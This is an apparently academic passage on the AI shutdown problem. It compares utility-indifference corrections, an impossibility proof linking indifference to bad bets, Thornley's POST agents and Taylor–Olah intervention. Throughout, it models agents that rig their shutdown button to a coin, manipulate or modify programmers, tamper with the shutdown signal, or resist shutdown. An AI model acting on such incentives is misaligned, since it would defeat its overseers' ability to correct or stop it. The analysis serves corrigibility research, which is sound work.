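The agent has to commit itself before the coin toss. Once it has seen tails, it can't get the value of heads by provoking a shutdown, so if it were free to reconsider, it would have no reason to start breaking things. It therefore needs something that will act without a further decision from it, such as an arm, a sub-agent or a change to its own code. This limits the danger somewhat, but an agent capable enough to need a shutdown button could probably build one of these.

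The agent may also want to stop certain presses. Suppose an arm already presses the button on heads. The button then stays unpressed only on tails, so leaving the arm in place scores 0, and the agent would give up almost 5 to remove it. The programmers could have the same effect as the arm. Soares and colleagues note that if the programmers would shut the agent down on seeing it receive what it regards as very good news, the agent has an incentive to modify them so that they no longer do so.

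This seems a worse fault than unnecessary shutdowns, because an outcome that scores extremely well on a mistaken $U_N$ may be one the programmers would want to interrupt. The guarantee that Carey and Everitt prove for indifferent agents does not cover this case, because it assumes that the overseer will still ask for a shutdown whenever one is needed. An agent that makes its programmers less willing to interrupt good news violates this assumption, whereas an arm that adds a press on tails need not.

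### Correcting each history separately

In the coin example, the agent learns how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed in a single observation. Only its first act comes before that observation, so the 2015 correction must be the same for heads and tails. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with more steps would need a correction for every partial history. Armstrong's original construction likewise compares only worlds with the same history up to the event. If the coin lands before the arm moves, it requires one correction for heads and another for tails.

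Write $e$ for the history between the first act and the press, and $W(a, e)$ for the average value of normal work without a press, given that act and that history. A single correction for the whole pressed branch gives the act an expected utility of

$$\sum_e P(e \mid \text{no press}\,; a)\,W(a, e),$$

while a separate correction for each history gives it

$$\sum_e P(e\,; a)\,W(a, e).$$

Building an arm can change the weights in the first sum but not those in the second, which are the plain probabilities of the histories and stay at one half each.

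For a numerical comparison, make the arm slightly unreliable, so that a press and its absence are both possible after either result.

| Coin | Probability of a press | Work if no press | Shutdown, one correction for the branch | Shutdown, one correction per history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Tails | 0.99 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Expected utility of the arm | | | **9.9** | **5** |

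With a single correction, the agent averages over all the unpressed cases, 99 per cent of which are heads, and scores the arm at 9.9. With separate corrections, shutting down on tails is worth only what the agent would have achieved on tails, which is zero. The arm then scores 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't build it if doing so loses any utility.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same principle to an agent that will switch from one reward function to another at a set time. Just after the switch, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the most reward it could still have expected under the old function, minus the reward it expects under the new one. Both expectations are calculated from the history the agent has actually reached, so an agent that has already been unlucky receives compensation only for its remaining prospects. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent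 acts optimally for the old reward function before the switch and for the new one afterwards.

### How finely to describe a history

Separate corrections work only if the designers divide the histories correctly. Suppose the arm is unreliable because its sensor misreads one toss in a hundred. The arm presses the button exactly when the sensor reads tails. The designers could define histories by the coin alone, or by the coin and the sensor together.

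| History | Probability | Probability of a press | Average work given no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, sensor reads heads | 0.495 | 0 | 10 |
| Heads, sensor reads tails | 0.005 | 1 | undefined |
| Tails, sensor reads heads | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, sensor reads tails | 0.495 | 1 | undefined |

Once a history includes the sensor reading, it determines whether a press will occur. In half of all cases the press is certain, so the average over unpressed cases is zero divided by zero and there is no correction to apply. The designers would have to choose a substitute. If they use zero, the arm scores 0.495 × 10 = 4.95. If they use the average over the histories in which the value is defined, it scores 9.9, and the agent again has a reason to build the arm.

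The same arm therefore scores 9.9 if all histories form one group and 5 if the coin divides them, and it has no definite score if the sensor reading also divides them. This is a form of partition sensitivity, but the partition here determines the agent's goals instead of an analyst's table. Dividing by the coin is right in this example because the coin affects the value of the work and still leaves the press uncertain. With real programmers, there may be no suitable way to divide the histories. They decide whether to press by looking at how the work is going, so a sufficiently detailed history would include their reasons and make the decision almost certain.

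Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward avoids dividing by zero because it uses what the agent could have achieved by keeping the old reward function, even if it had no chance of doing so. This requires a model of what would have happened without the change, which conditioning on no press can't supply when a press was certain.

### Why the groups can't be merged

Lemma 3.1 of Armstrong's 2010 report allows one correction to cover many groups of worlds. If it held in general, a finer description would do no harm. Let $S$ be any collection of groups $E^1, E^2, \dots$, and let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be the parts of $S$ in which $X = 1$ and $X = 0$. The lemma is that, after each group is corrected separately, $S_1$ and $S_0$ also have the same average utility.

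The proof assumes that $X = 1$ has the same probability $p$ in every group. The share of $S_1$ that belongs to group $i$ is then

$$\frac{P(E^i_1)}{P(S_1)} = \frac{p\,P(E^i)}{p\,P(S)} = \frac{P(E^i)}{P(S)},$$

and the same calculation with $1 - p$ gives an identical share of $S_0$. The two averages give each group the same weight, and within each group the two branches are already equal, so the averages agree.

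The first step fails with the unreliable arm, because the probability of a press is 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails. After separate corrections, the pressed and unpressed branches are both worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. But 99 per cent of the pressed cases are tails, so they average 0.1, while the unpressed cases average 9.9.

Armstrong also suggested that people could use the lemma to check that the correction was still in place. They could take any collection of worlds they could distinguish and see whether the two branches had equal averages. With the arm, this check gives the wrong answer. An agent with separate corrections has no interest in the arm but fails the check, because its averages are 0.1 and 9.9. An agent with a single correction values both branches at 9.9 and passes, even though it wants to build the arm.

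Refining the correction so that it depends on what the agent has observed by the time of the press also changes the value of a plan. Building the arm is then worth 9.9 to an agent that stays ignorant of the coin and 5 to one that will have looked, so the agent has a reason not to look.

A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* constructed an agent that exploits something similar. The agent builds a sub-agent and then sleeps for the rest of the game, so it observes nothing that happens afterwards. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also make 42 staples, and it can press a button that changes the original agent's goal from paperclips to staples. If the sub-agent never presses the button, the original agent scores the average number of paperclips, 5.5. If the sub-agent presses the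 button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the button goes unpressed only when it receives 6 to 10 units, for an average of 8 paperclips. The correction replaces the value of the 42 staples with 8, so the original agent scores 8 whether or not the button is pressed.

According to an earlier reply in the discussion, comparing only cases with the same amount of material would remove the gain. This is true if the correction uses the amount the sub-agent actually received, but not if it uses only what the sleeping agent knows, because then every amount belongs to the same history.

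### A random event after the press

The solution in that thread returns to Armstrong's idea of a signal that occasionally fails. *Indifference utility functions*, a short note on the method, gives the formula. The agent has the utility function $U_N$ if there is no press, and also if there is a press but the signal fails. If the signal gets through, its utility is $U_S + C$, where

$$C = E[U_N \mid \text{press, signal fails}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press, signal gets through}].$$

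Unlike the 2015 correction, $C$ compares pressed cases only with other pressed cases. The expected utility of a first act is therefore

$$P(\text{no press}\,; a)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] + P(\text{press}\,; a)\,E[U_N \mid \text{press, signal fails}\,; a].$$

If the signal is equally likely to fail whatever the amount of material, a failed press leaves the sub-agent with between 1 and 5 units, or 3 on average. The plan now scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the gain disappears. The arm that presses the button on tails likewise scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A failure must be possible after every press, but it can be as rare as the designers like. If it depends on a quantum measurement, even a more detailed history can't determine whether it will happen.

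One drawback of this design is that the agent is indifferent to the signal but not to the press. The agent in the earlier example could leave its button alone, with work worth 10 and a 0.5 probability of a press, or talk the programmers out of pressing it, with work worth 9 and a 0.1 probability of a press. If the programmers would cut the power when the signal failed, so that the agent's work would be worth nothing after any press, then leaving the button alone scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and talking the programmers out of it scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The 2015 correction would have reversed this ranking, with scores of 10 and 9.

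The agent must also be unable to affect the random event. An agent that can tamper with the wire can build a new improbability drive. It makes sure that somebody presses the button and that the signal fails only if the coin lands heads, so the plan scores 10.

Even slight tampering is enough. Suppose the signal normally fails once in a hundred presses, and the agent changes the wire before the toss so that the signal fails with probability 0.019 on heads and 0.001 on tails. The overall probability of a failure is still 0.01, so designers who only counted failures would notice nothing, and the failure still meets the definition of an unriggable event. Yet 95 per cent of failures now occur on heads, and if the button is always pressed, the plan scores 9.5.

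If the failure is independent of the agent's act, of the press and of everything that happens before the signal, no such device can work. When the agent considers a press that comes with some earlier event $e$, such as tails or a losing ticket, the weight it gives to the combination is

$$P(\text{press}\,; a)\,P(e \mid \text{press, signal fails}\,; a) = P(\text{press and } e\,; a),$$

because learning that the signal failed provides no information about $e$. The right-hand side is the true probability. The agent therefore judges the coin and the lottery correctly, and connecting them to its button can't make them look any better.

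The agent still misjudges anything that depends on the signal itself. After a press, it acts as if the signal were certain to fail, when it almost never fails. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that Armstrong's version leads agents to behave as if they had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Such an agent could easily lose everything it owns.

Suppose the signal fails once in a thousand presses, and the agent has assets worth 10. The agent tells a businessperson that it will have its button pressed and offers a bet. The businessperson receives all the agent's assets if the signal gets through, and otherwise pays the agent 100. The businessperson expects to gain 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89 and accepts.

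The agent values the bet at 110 and doing nothing at 10. It loses the 10 only if the signal gets through, and the correction then raises its utility to what it would have had if the signal had failed and it had won the bet. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the agent shuts down and the businessperson takes the assets.

Worse odds would not deter the agent. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* observes that it will bet at any odds against its goal ever changing. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the general pattern with a coin. When an agent's reward is a fixed constant on heads, a bet on tails makes no difference to its reward if the coin lands heads, so it is as willing to bet on tails as an agent that is certain of tails. In the deal with the businessperson, a prize of 0.01 would persuade the agent to stake everything. It would also have the button pressed to make the bet,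 although the third desideratum requires that it have no incentive to cause a press.

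## Why indifference conflicts with sensible betting

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on an online forum, shows that no agent can be indifferent to an event and also bet sensibly in every possible situation, unless its preferences are circular. A better correction term is therefore not enough to fix an agent that stakes everything it owns on its shutdown signal failing.

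### Two reasonable conditions

The proof concerns an agent with a utility function $U$ whose designers want it to be indifferent to some event, such as a button press. The proof places two conditions on the agent's preferences between any acts $A$ and $B$.

*Sane pure bets* is the condition that the agent prefers $A$ if

$$P(\text{press} \mid A) = P(\text{press} \mid B) \quad\text{and}\quad E[U \mid A] > E[U \mid B].$$

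When two acts make it equally likely that an agent's shutdown button will be pressed, the agent should do its job as well as it can. This is one way to make precise the demand that the agent should otherwise maximise its normal utility.

*Weak indifference* is the condition that the agent prefers $A$ if

$$E[U \mid A, \text{press}] > E[U \mid B, \text{press}] \quad\text{and}\quad E[U \mid A, \text{no press}] > E[U \mid B, \text{no press}].$$

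An agent that chose $B$ would accept less utility in both cases and could gain only a change in the probability of a press. Weak indifference therefore requires that the agent give up no utility to cause or prevent a press.

### Northland and Southland

Two countries, Northland and Southland, are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can bet on the winner, and a successful bet pays 1. Its designers want it to be indifferent to which country wins. A courier will take the bet to either country, but he charges a fee of 0.1 if the bet is against the country he visits, because carrying it there is dangerous. He will also urge the king he visits to surrender, and he is so persuasive that this leaves the country with only a 0.1 chance of winning.

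| Act | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.0 = 0.1 |
| NS: visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8 |
| SS: visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 |
| SN: visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8 |

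The two conditions imply four preferences:

1. NS over NN, by sane pure bets. Northland has a 0.1 chance of winning either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. SS over NS, by weak indifference. SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
3. SN over SS, by sane pure bets. Northland has a 0.9 chance of winning either way, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. NN over SN, by weak indifference. NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins.

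So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whichever act it picks, it prefers another.

One can construct a problem like this for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes. Not every situation contains a cycle, and an agent with only one option violates neither condition. But an agent guaranteed by design to be weakly indifferent everywhere will take some foolish bet if anyone offers it.

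### Where the cycle comes from

Weak indifference is the looser form of the sure-thing principle, which can fail when an act changes the probability of the event. Here, sending the courier to Southland instead of Northland raises Northland's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9. For someone betting on Southland, this choice saves the fee of 0.1 but lowers the chance of winning the bet from 0.9 to 0.1, which reduces expected winnings by 0.8. Weak indifference accounts for the fee but not for this larger loss.

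If the courier kept quiet, Northland would have the same chance $q$ of winning wherever he went. The expected utilities would be $q$ for NN, $q - 0.1$ for SN, $1 - q$ for SS and $0.9 - q$ for NS. Whatever $q$ is, NN would be better than SN and SS better than NS, as weak indifference requires, and there would be no cycle. In general, when no act affects the event, sane pure bets applies to every pair of acts and implies weak indifference.

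A small influence is enough to bring the cycle back. Suppose that a visit leaves a country with a chance $r$ of winning and that the fee is $f$. NN and SS are then each worth $r$, while NS and SN are each worth $1 - r - f$, so the cycle appears whenever $r < (1 - f)/2$. With a fee of 0.1, the courier has to reduce a country's chance of winning to below 0.45. Any $r$ below one half produces the cycle if the fee is small enough.

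Replacing weak indifference with a more modest condition does not avoid it if the agent has transitive preferences and satisfies sane pure bets. Under the modest condition, the agent is indifferent between two acts if they have equal expected utility given a press and equal expected utility given no press. Together with sane pure bets, this implies weak indifference. If the courier waived his fee for taking a bet on Southland to Northland, the agent would prefer this act to NS by sane pure bets, since it saves the fee and has the same effect on the war. By the modest condition, the agent would be indifferent between this act and SS, since both pay 0 if Northland wins and 1 if Southland does. The agent must therefore prefer SS to NS. A commenter asked how to construct such an intermediate act in general. It may not be among the agent's real options, so the argument requires preferences over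 hypothetical acts, much as Savage's theory does.

An agent with consistent preferences must give up at least one of the four. An ordinary maximiser of $U$ gives up weak indifference and values both NS and SN at 0.8. The agent with the 2015 correction term ranks acts by their expected utility given no press. If a Northland victory stands for no press, it ranks NN first (1.0), then SN (0.9), SS (0) and NS (−0.1). It satisfies weak indifference but prefers NN to NS, although NS has the same effect on the war and is worth eight times as much.

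A commenter on the proof gave a more realistic version of the story. Visiting Northland stands for alarming the evaluators, who will then probably shut the agent down. Betting on Northland stands for starting expensive projects, such as factories, that somebody would have to wind down after a shutdown. Betting on Southland stands for cautious work that can stop at any moment. The 2015 agent would both alarm its evaluators and build the factories, despite a 90 per cent chance that it couldn't use them.

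Another commenter suggested letting the agent toss a coin between NS and SN, which keeps the expected utility of 0.8 and leaves each country with an even chance of winning. This doesn't rescue weak indifference, and it reveals a further problem. The toss between NS and SN has an expected utility of 0.8 whichever country wins, while a toss between SS and NN has an expected utility of 0.1 whichever country wins. Weak indifference therefore favours the toss between NS and SN, even though it also favours SS over NS and NN over SN. Even without sane pure bets, this violates the *Independence* axiom of standard expected utility theory if the agent's preferences are transitive. The axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is preferred.

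### The conflict remains with better states

The agent still ranks acts by their expected utility given no press when we replace the states "press" and "no press" with the results of a fair coin toss, which it can't influence. The following calculation uses these new states and treats a press as one of the outcomes. Choosing better states corrected the student's verdict in the exam example, but it doesn't change the agent's ranking here.

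| Act | Heads | Tails | Expected utility given no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| (press, 10) | press | 10 | **10** |
| (4, 10) | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| (press, 0) | press | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | **2** |

The first two acts have the same outcome on tails, and so do the last two. In both pairs, the agent chooses between a press and 4 on heads. Savage's postulate P2 requires it to choose the same way each time, but it prefers the press in the first pair and the 4 in the second. A press on heads removes heads from the average, so if tails is worth $y$, the agent prefers the press to 4 exactly when $y$ is more than 4.

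These preferences violate P2, so no single probability measure over the states can reproduce them, whatever utility the press has. The columns are right here, so the fault is in the rule, whereas the student's only mistake was the choice of columns. An agent that received separate compensation for each side of the coin would value a press on heads at the 4 it had missed, and so would be indifferent in both comparisons, as P2 allows.

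### Are these the right conditions?

The commenter who retold the war story argues that sane pure bets would endorse manipulation, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose an AI system's task is to increase human intelligence. It could run careful studies and cooperate with people at each stage, or it could release a virus that makes people more intelligent and rewrites their values so that they love the system and never want to shut it down. If the probability of a press is close to zero in both cases, and the virus works sooner, sane pure bets favours the virus.

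This is a good objection to the condition as stated, which compares only the overall probability of a press. However, the proof needs only a weaker condition. In both comparisons that use the condition, the courier makes the same visit and only the bet differs, so the two acts influence the war in the same way. Restricting the condition to pairs like these excludes the virus and still lets us derive the cycle. The commenter's remedy, causal utility mixing, replaces conditioning on the press with intervening on it.

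A more radical reply is that weak indifference is the wrong aim. One commenter thinks that agents should want to shut down if their users want them to. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once its owner asks. The agent would not need weak indifference, so the cycle would not arise.

Someone in the discussion replied that an agent that wants to shut down only if its users want it to has a reason to influence what they want. It could do this by being helpful, or by deceiving them about how helpful it is. An agent with the right goals would choose to be helpful, but indifference is meant for agents whose designers got the goals wrong.

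### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, considers the same kind of agent. The first two lines of defence are to train agents that always do what we want and agents that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley proposes a third in case both fail. The theorems showing that agents will rarely lack a preference about shutdown assume that agents have complete preferences, so Thornley drops this assumption.

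A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under the proposal, called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

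Lacking a preference in this sense is different from valuing two things equally. Suppose you like chocolate chips and choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. If you valued the two flavors equally, adding chocolate chips to the mint would make you choose it every time. But you might still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chips, while always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. Your preferences are then incomplete. Your lack of preference between ice creams has limits, since adding raisins to the mint might make you choose pistachio every time. A POST-agent has no such limit, and no number of extra paperclips will make it prefer a long life to a short one.

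Real agents choose between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every length of life a positive probability, whatever it does. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything it had against that length for no gain.

Thornley first extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths. This step needs three further assumptions. An agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. Its preferences must not form a cycle. If it has any preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths, it must prefer an option that is better in nearly every state and worse in none.

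The next assumption is that an agent won't pay to shift probability between options if it has no preference among them. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't give the owner a dollar to bias the wheel.

Together these assumptions imply *Neutrality*: if two lotteries cover the same lengths, and the first is at least as good given every length and better given at least one, the agent always chooses the first. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

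| Act | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if shutdown comes after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, but a neutral agent allows the shutdown, because it makes one more paperclip that way given either length. More generally, a neutral agent that never chooses an option when it prefers another available one will not resist shutdown if resisting leaves it worse off given each length. Thornley expects that resisting nearly always will, since it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. An agent might still block its shutdown button by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, so the designers should provide several ways of shutting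 it down.

Neutrality doesn't settle whether the agent should invest. Suppose it can earn \$1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and \$3 later. The first option is better given a short life and the second is better given a long one. With some further axioms, Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, by which the agent chooses $A$ over $B$ if

$$\sum_l u_l(A_l) > \sum_l u_l(B_l),$$

where $u_l(A_l)$ is the expected utility of $A$ given a life of length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear. Earning the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. By changing the scales of the functions $u_l$, designers can make the agent behave as if the lengths had any fixed probabilities they like. Thornley considers this an advantage over the proposals of Armstrong and Holtman, whose agents act as if they were certain to stay switched on and therefore invest even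 when they will almost surely be gone before the investment pays.

Neutrality implies weak indifference, with lengths of life in place of "press" and "no press", so the impossibility proof applies and Thornley's agent must violate sane pure bets. Let a Northland victory stand for a long life and a Southland victory for a short one. With equal weights on the two lengths, NN and SS each score 1 and NS and SN each score 0.8, so the agent's ranking is the opposite of an expected-utility maximiser's. It will accept a bet that wins 10 if its life is long and loses 9 if it is short, even if the probability of a long life is one in a thousand. This is foolish, but a neutral agent's weights at least limit how bad the odds it accepts can be, whereas the 2015 agent will accept any odds on a bet that nobody presses the button.

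### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail for non-payment, you will wish you had kept the money. This argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley anticipates Thorstad's objection with a similar case from Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for \$10. You should pay because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a broken one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life with more paperclips over a shorter life with fewer.

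I think a fair verdict is that this acquits the agent but leaves its designers with a bill.

The agent's users do have preferences between lives of different lengths. In a game Thorstad describes, an agent can press a button to delay its shutdown by three steps, which gives it time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a POST-agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax".

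One of Thornley's own examples shows how much neutrality can cost the user. An agent can earn \$1 for its user by working or \$2 by stealing, and it will earn another \$100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 0.99 chance of still running if it works and a 0.01 chance if it steals, so the user can expect \$100 from working and \$3 from stealing. A neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in \$1 more whether or not the agent is still running afterwards. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to treat theft as bad. This is reasonable for theft, but people would have to do the same for every kind of misconduct that the agent, if it weren't neutral, would avoid only because it leads to shutdown. Some of that misconduct may do serious harm the first time.

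Neutral agents can also exploit correlations, like the agent that built an arm to press its button on tails. In Thornley's version, a coin toss decides whether the agent's last step will earn \$3 or nothing. If the result is bad, the agent will certainly live to take that step. If the result is good, it has only a 0.2 chance of doing so, but it can raise this to 0.8 by building a robot in advance. A neutral agent builds the robot because doing so increases its average earnings given a long life from \$2.50 to about \$3.33 and makes no difference given a short life.

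Thornley's main reply is that building the robot costs something. With equal weights on the two lengths, any cost above about \$0.42 deters the agent. But this threshold rises in proportion to the prize, so if the last step could earn \$3,000, the agent would pay up to about \$417. Thornley adds that a neutral agent would make such arrangements as cheaply as possible, probably without hiding them, so people would have a chance to notice and shut it down.

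The length of the agent's life may also be evidence of how powerful it is. Suppose an agent would conclude, if it resisted and survived, that it can make 10 paperclips in its second step instead of 2. Resisting then scores 0 given a short life and 10 given a long one, while allowing shutdown scores 1 and 3. Neutrality no longer rules out resistance, and Neutrality+ with equal weights recommends it. Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This answer depends on the agent having such beliefs about itself, which nobody can guarantee.

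An agent with incomplete preferences may also have a reason to complete them, because a series of trades can leave it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to know whether they can train an agent to do it. Thornley also concedes that neutral agents violate Independence, which exposes them to similar losses. He again expects that any attempt by these agents to change their own preferences would take a lot of resources and be easy to notice.

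The training method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tried it on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to vary the length of their lives at random while pursuing their goals well given each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to language models and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown would happen. Before training, Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1 per cent afterwards. A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the trained models have only part of the disposition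 that Thornley's theorem assumes.

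## Replacing conditioning with intervention

The agent with the 2015 correction term builds an arm to press its button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. Soares and colleagues thought that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might remove this incentive, and left the details to later work. Most proposals since then treat the press as an outside intervention, as Pearl's *do* operator does. To simplify the arithmetic, assume from here on that shutting down is worth 0 instead of 2. Under the 2015 correction, watching the coin still scores 5 and building the arm still scores 10.

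### Managing the news

Lewis complained in 1981 that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Joe, who may carry the gene for a fatal disease, would follow such a policy if he became an athlete to get evidence that he lacks the gene. The agent does something similar when it builds the arm to get good news about the coin.

Unlike an evidential decision theorist, who conditions on the act, this agent conditions on the button. The coin lands heads half the time whether or not the arm is built, so building the arm is not evidence about the coin. An evidential decision theorist who valued work on heads at 10, and both work on tails and shutdown at 0, would therefore value watching and building the arm at 5 each, and would not give up any value to build it.

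Turning the agent into a causal decision theorist wouldn't help either. The model in *Corrigibility* already has a separate probability distribution for each first act, which can be read as the probabilities that the act would bring about. On that reading, the agent would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem that didn't involve its button, but it would still build the arm. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* makes the same point about a formula that intervenes on the agent's policy but conditions on the button, saying that the agent can still "gerrymander" the probabilities.

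Some philosophers think managing the news is not always a mistake. Gallow argues in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that evidential theorists manage the wrong kind of news. An act can be a sign that circumstances are already favorable, which is no reason to perform it, or a sign that the act itself would do a lot of good, which Gallow thinks is a reason. The arm provides only the first kind of news, so it isn't justified even on this more lenient view.

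### Weighing the two functions in fixed proportions

Arbital discusses a rule that gives each utility function a fixed weight, whatever the real probability of a press:

$$0.75\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] + 0.25\,E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,; a].$$

The agent gains nothing from just making a press more or less likely, since that probability doesn't appear in the formula. The rule also fixes a defect in the 2015 correction, which left the agent unwilling to give up any utility to keep shutdown working. In the earlier example, machines that stop on command scored 9.9 under $U_N$ and 2 under $U_S$, while machines that ignore the command scored 10 and −1,000. With fixed weights, the machines that stop score 7.925 and the others −242.5.

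But the rule still conditions on the button, so it still favors building the arm. Suppose there is a tiny chance that somebody presses the button by accident, so that both averages are defined for both acts. Watching the coin then scores about 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and building the arm scores about 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.

In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. All the strikes then fall in the press branch, which has a weight of 0.25, so the agent acts as if it had cut the risk to 25 per cent. By the same method, it can buy a lottery ticket, arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses, and act as if the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

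Suppose survival is worth 100 under $U_N$ and a strike 0, and $U_S$ does not depend on asteroids. A rocket that cuts the risk of a strike to 20 per cent scores 0.75 × 80 = 60. Connecting the button to the asteroid scores 75 but leaves the risk at 99 per cent. The agent therefore prefers the connection, and once it has made it, the rocket would add nothing to its score.

### Looking for a stable act

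One might suspect that the trouble comes from using the wrong probability for the press. Arbital describes a rule that treats this probability as fixed while the agent compares its options, but requires it to be correct for the act that the agent finally chooses. An act $a_0$ is *stable* if it maximises

$$P(\text{no press}\,; a_0)\,E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,; a] + P(\text{press}\,; a_0)\,E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,; a]$$

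over all the available acts $a$.

There may be no act that is best when the probability of a press is held fixed at the value that act produces. Suppose the agent facing the asteroid starts with a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button. Holding this chance fixed, it plans to press if and only if the asteroid strikes, which seems to reduce the risk of a strike to 10 per cent. But under this plan the chance of a press is 99 per cent. Holding that fixed, the agent does better to press if and only if the asteroid misses, which seems to reduce the risk to 1 per cent. The chance of a press is then 1 per cent, so the first plan looks better again.

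Arbital's cycle occurs only if an asteroid strike lowers $U_S$ by more than 1/99 as much as it lowers $U_N$. If $U_S$ did not depend on asteroids, pressing the button if an asteroid strikes would remain the best plan when a press has a probability of 0.99, so the plan would be stable.

With the coin, the only stable act is building the arm, which is the wrong act. If the agent expects to watch, the probability of a press is practically zero, and building the arm scores 10 against 5 for watching, so watching is unstable. If the agent expects to build the arm, the probability is 0.5, and building it still scores higher, at 0.5 × 10 = 5 against 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for watching.

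### Setting the button from outside

The proposal that Arbital was leading up to comes from two AI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah. Taylor and Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, replace conditioning on the button with intervening on it. When the agent expects to perform $a_0$, it scores each act $a$ by

$$v_{a_0}(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid do(a_0))\;E[U \mid do(a), do(b)],$$

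where $b$ is either "press" or "no press", and $U$ is $U_N$ without a press and $U_S$ with one. The agent works out how likely a press is if it performs $a_0$. It then imagines performing $a$ while somebody sets the button from outside with those probabilities, paying no attention to the coin or anything else.

In this calculation, an arm can't make the button press depend on the coin, because the imagined setting of the button overrides the arm. If the agent expects to watch, it imagines an unpressed button, and both acts score 5. If it expects to build the arm, it imagines that the button is pressed half the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails, and both acts score 2.5. Since the acts tie in each case, watching is the only stable act if building the arm lowers the score at all.

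Taylor and Olah prove that a stable choice always exists if the agent can randomise, although there may be no single act that is stable. They illustrate this with a game in which the agent has four options.

| Act | Does it lead to a press? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
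| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

If the agent expects to shut down at once or to destroy the button, nobody will press it, and with the button held unpressed the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it expects to make 10 paperclips or to press the button itself, the button will be pressed, and with the button held pressed the agent would do better to shut down at once. The only stable choice is to toss a fair coin between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips, which then both score 5.

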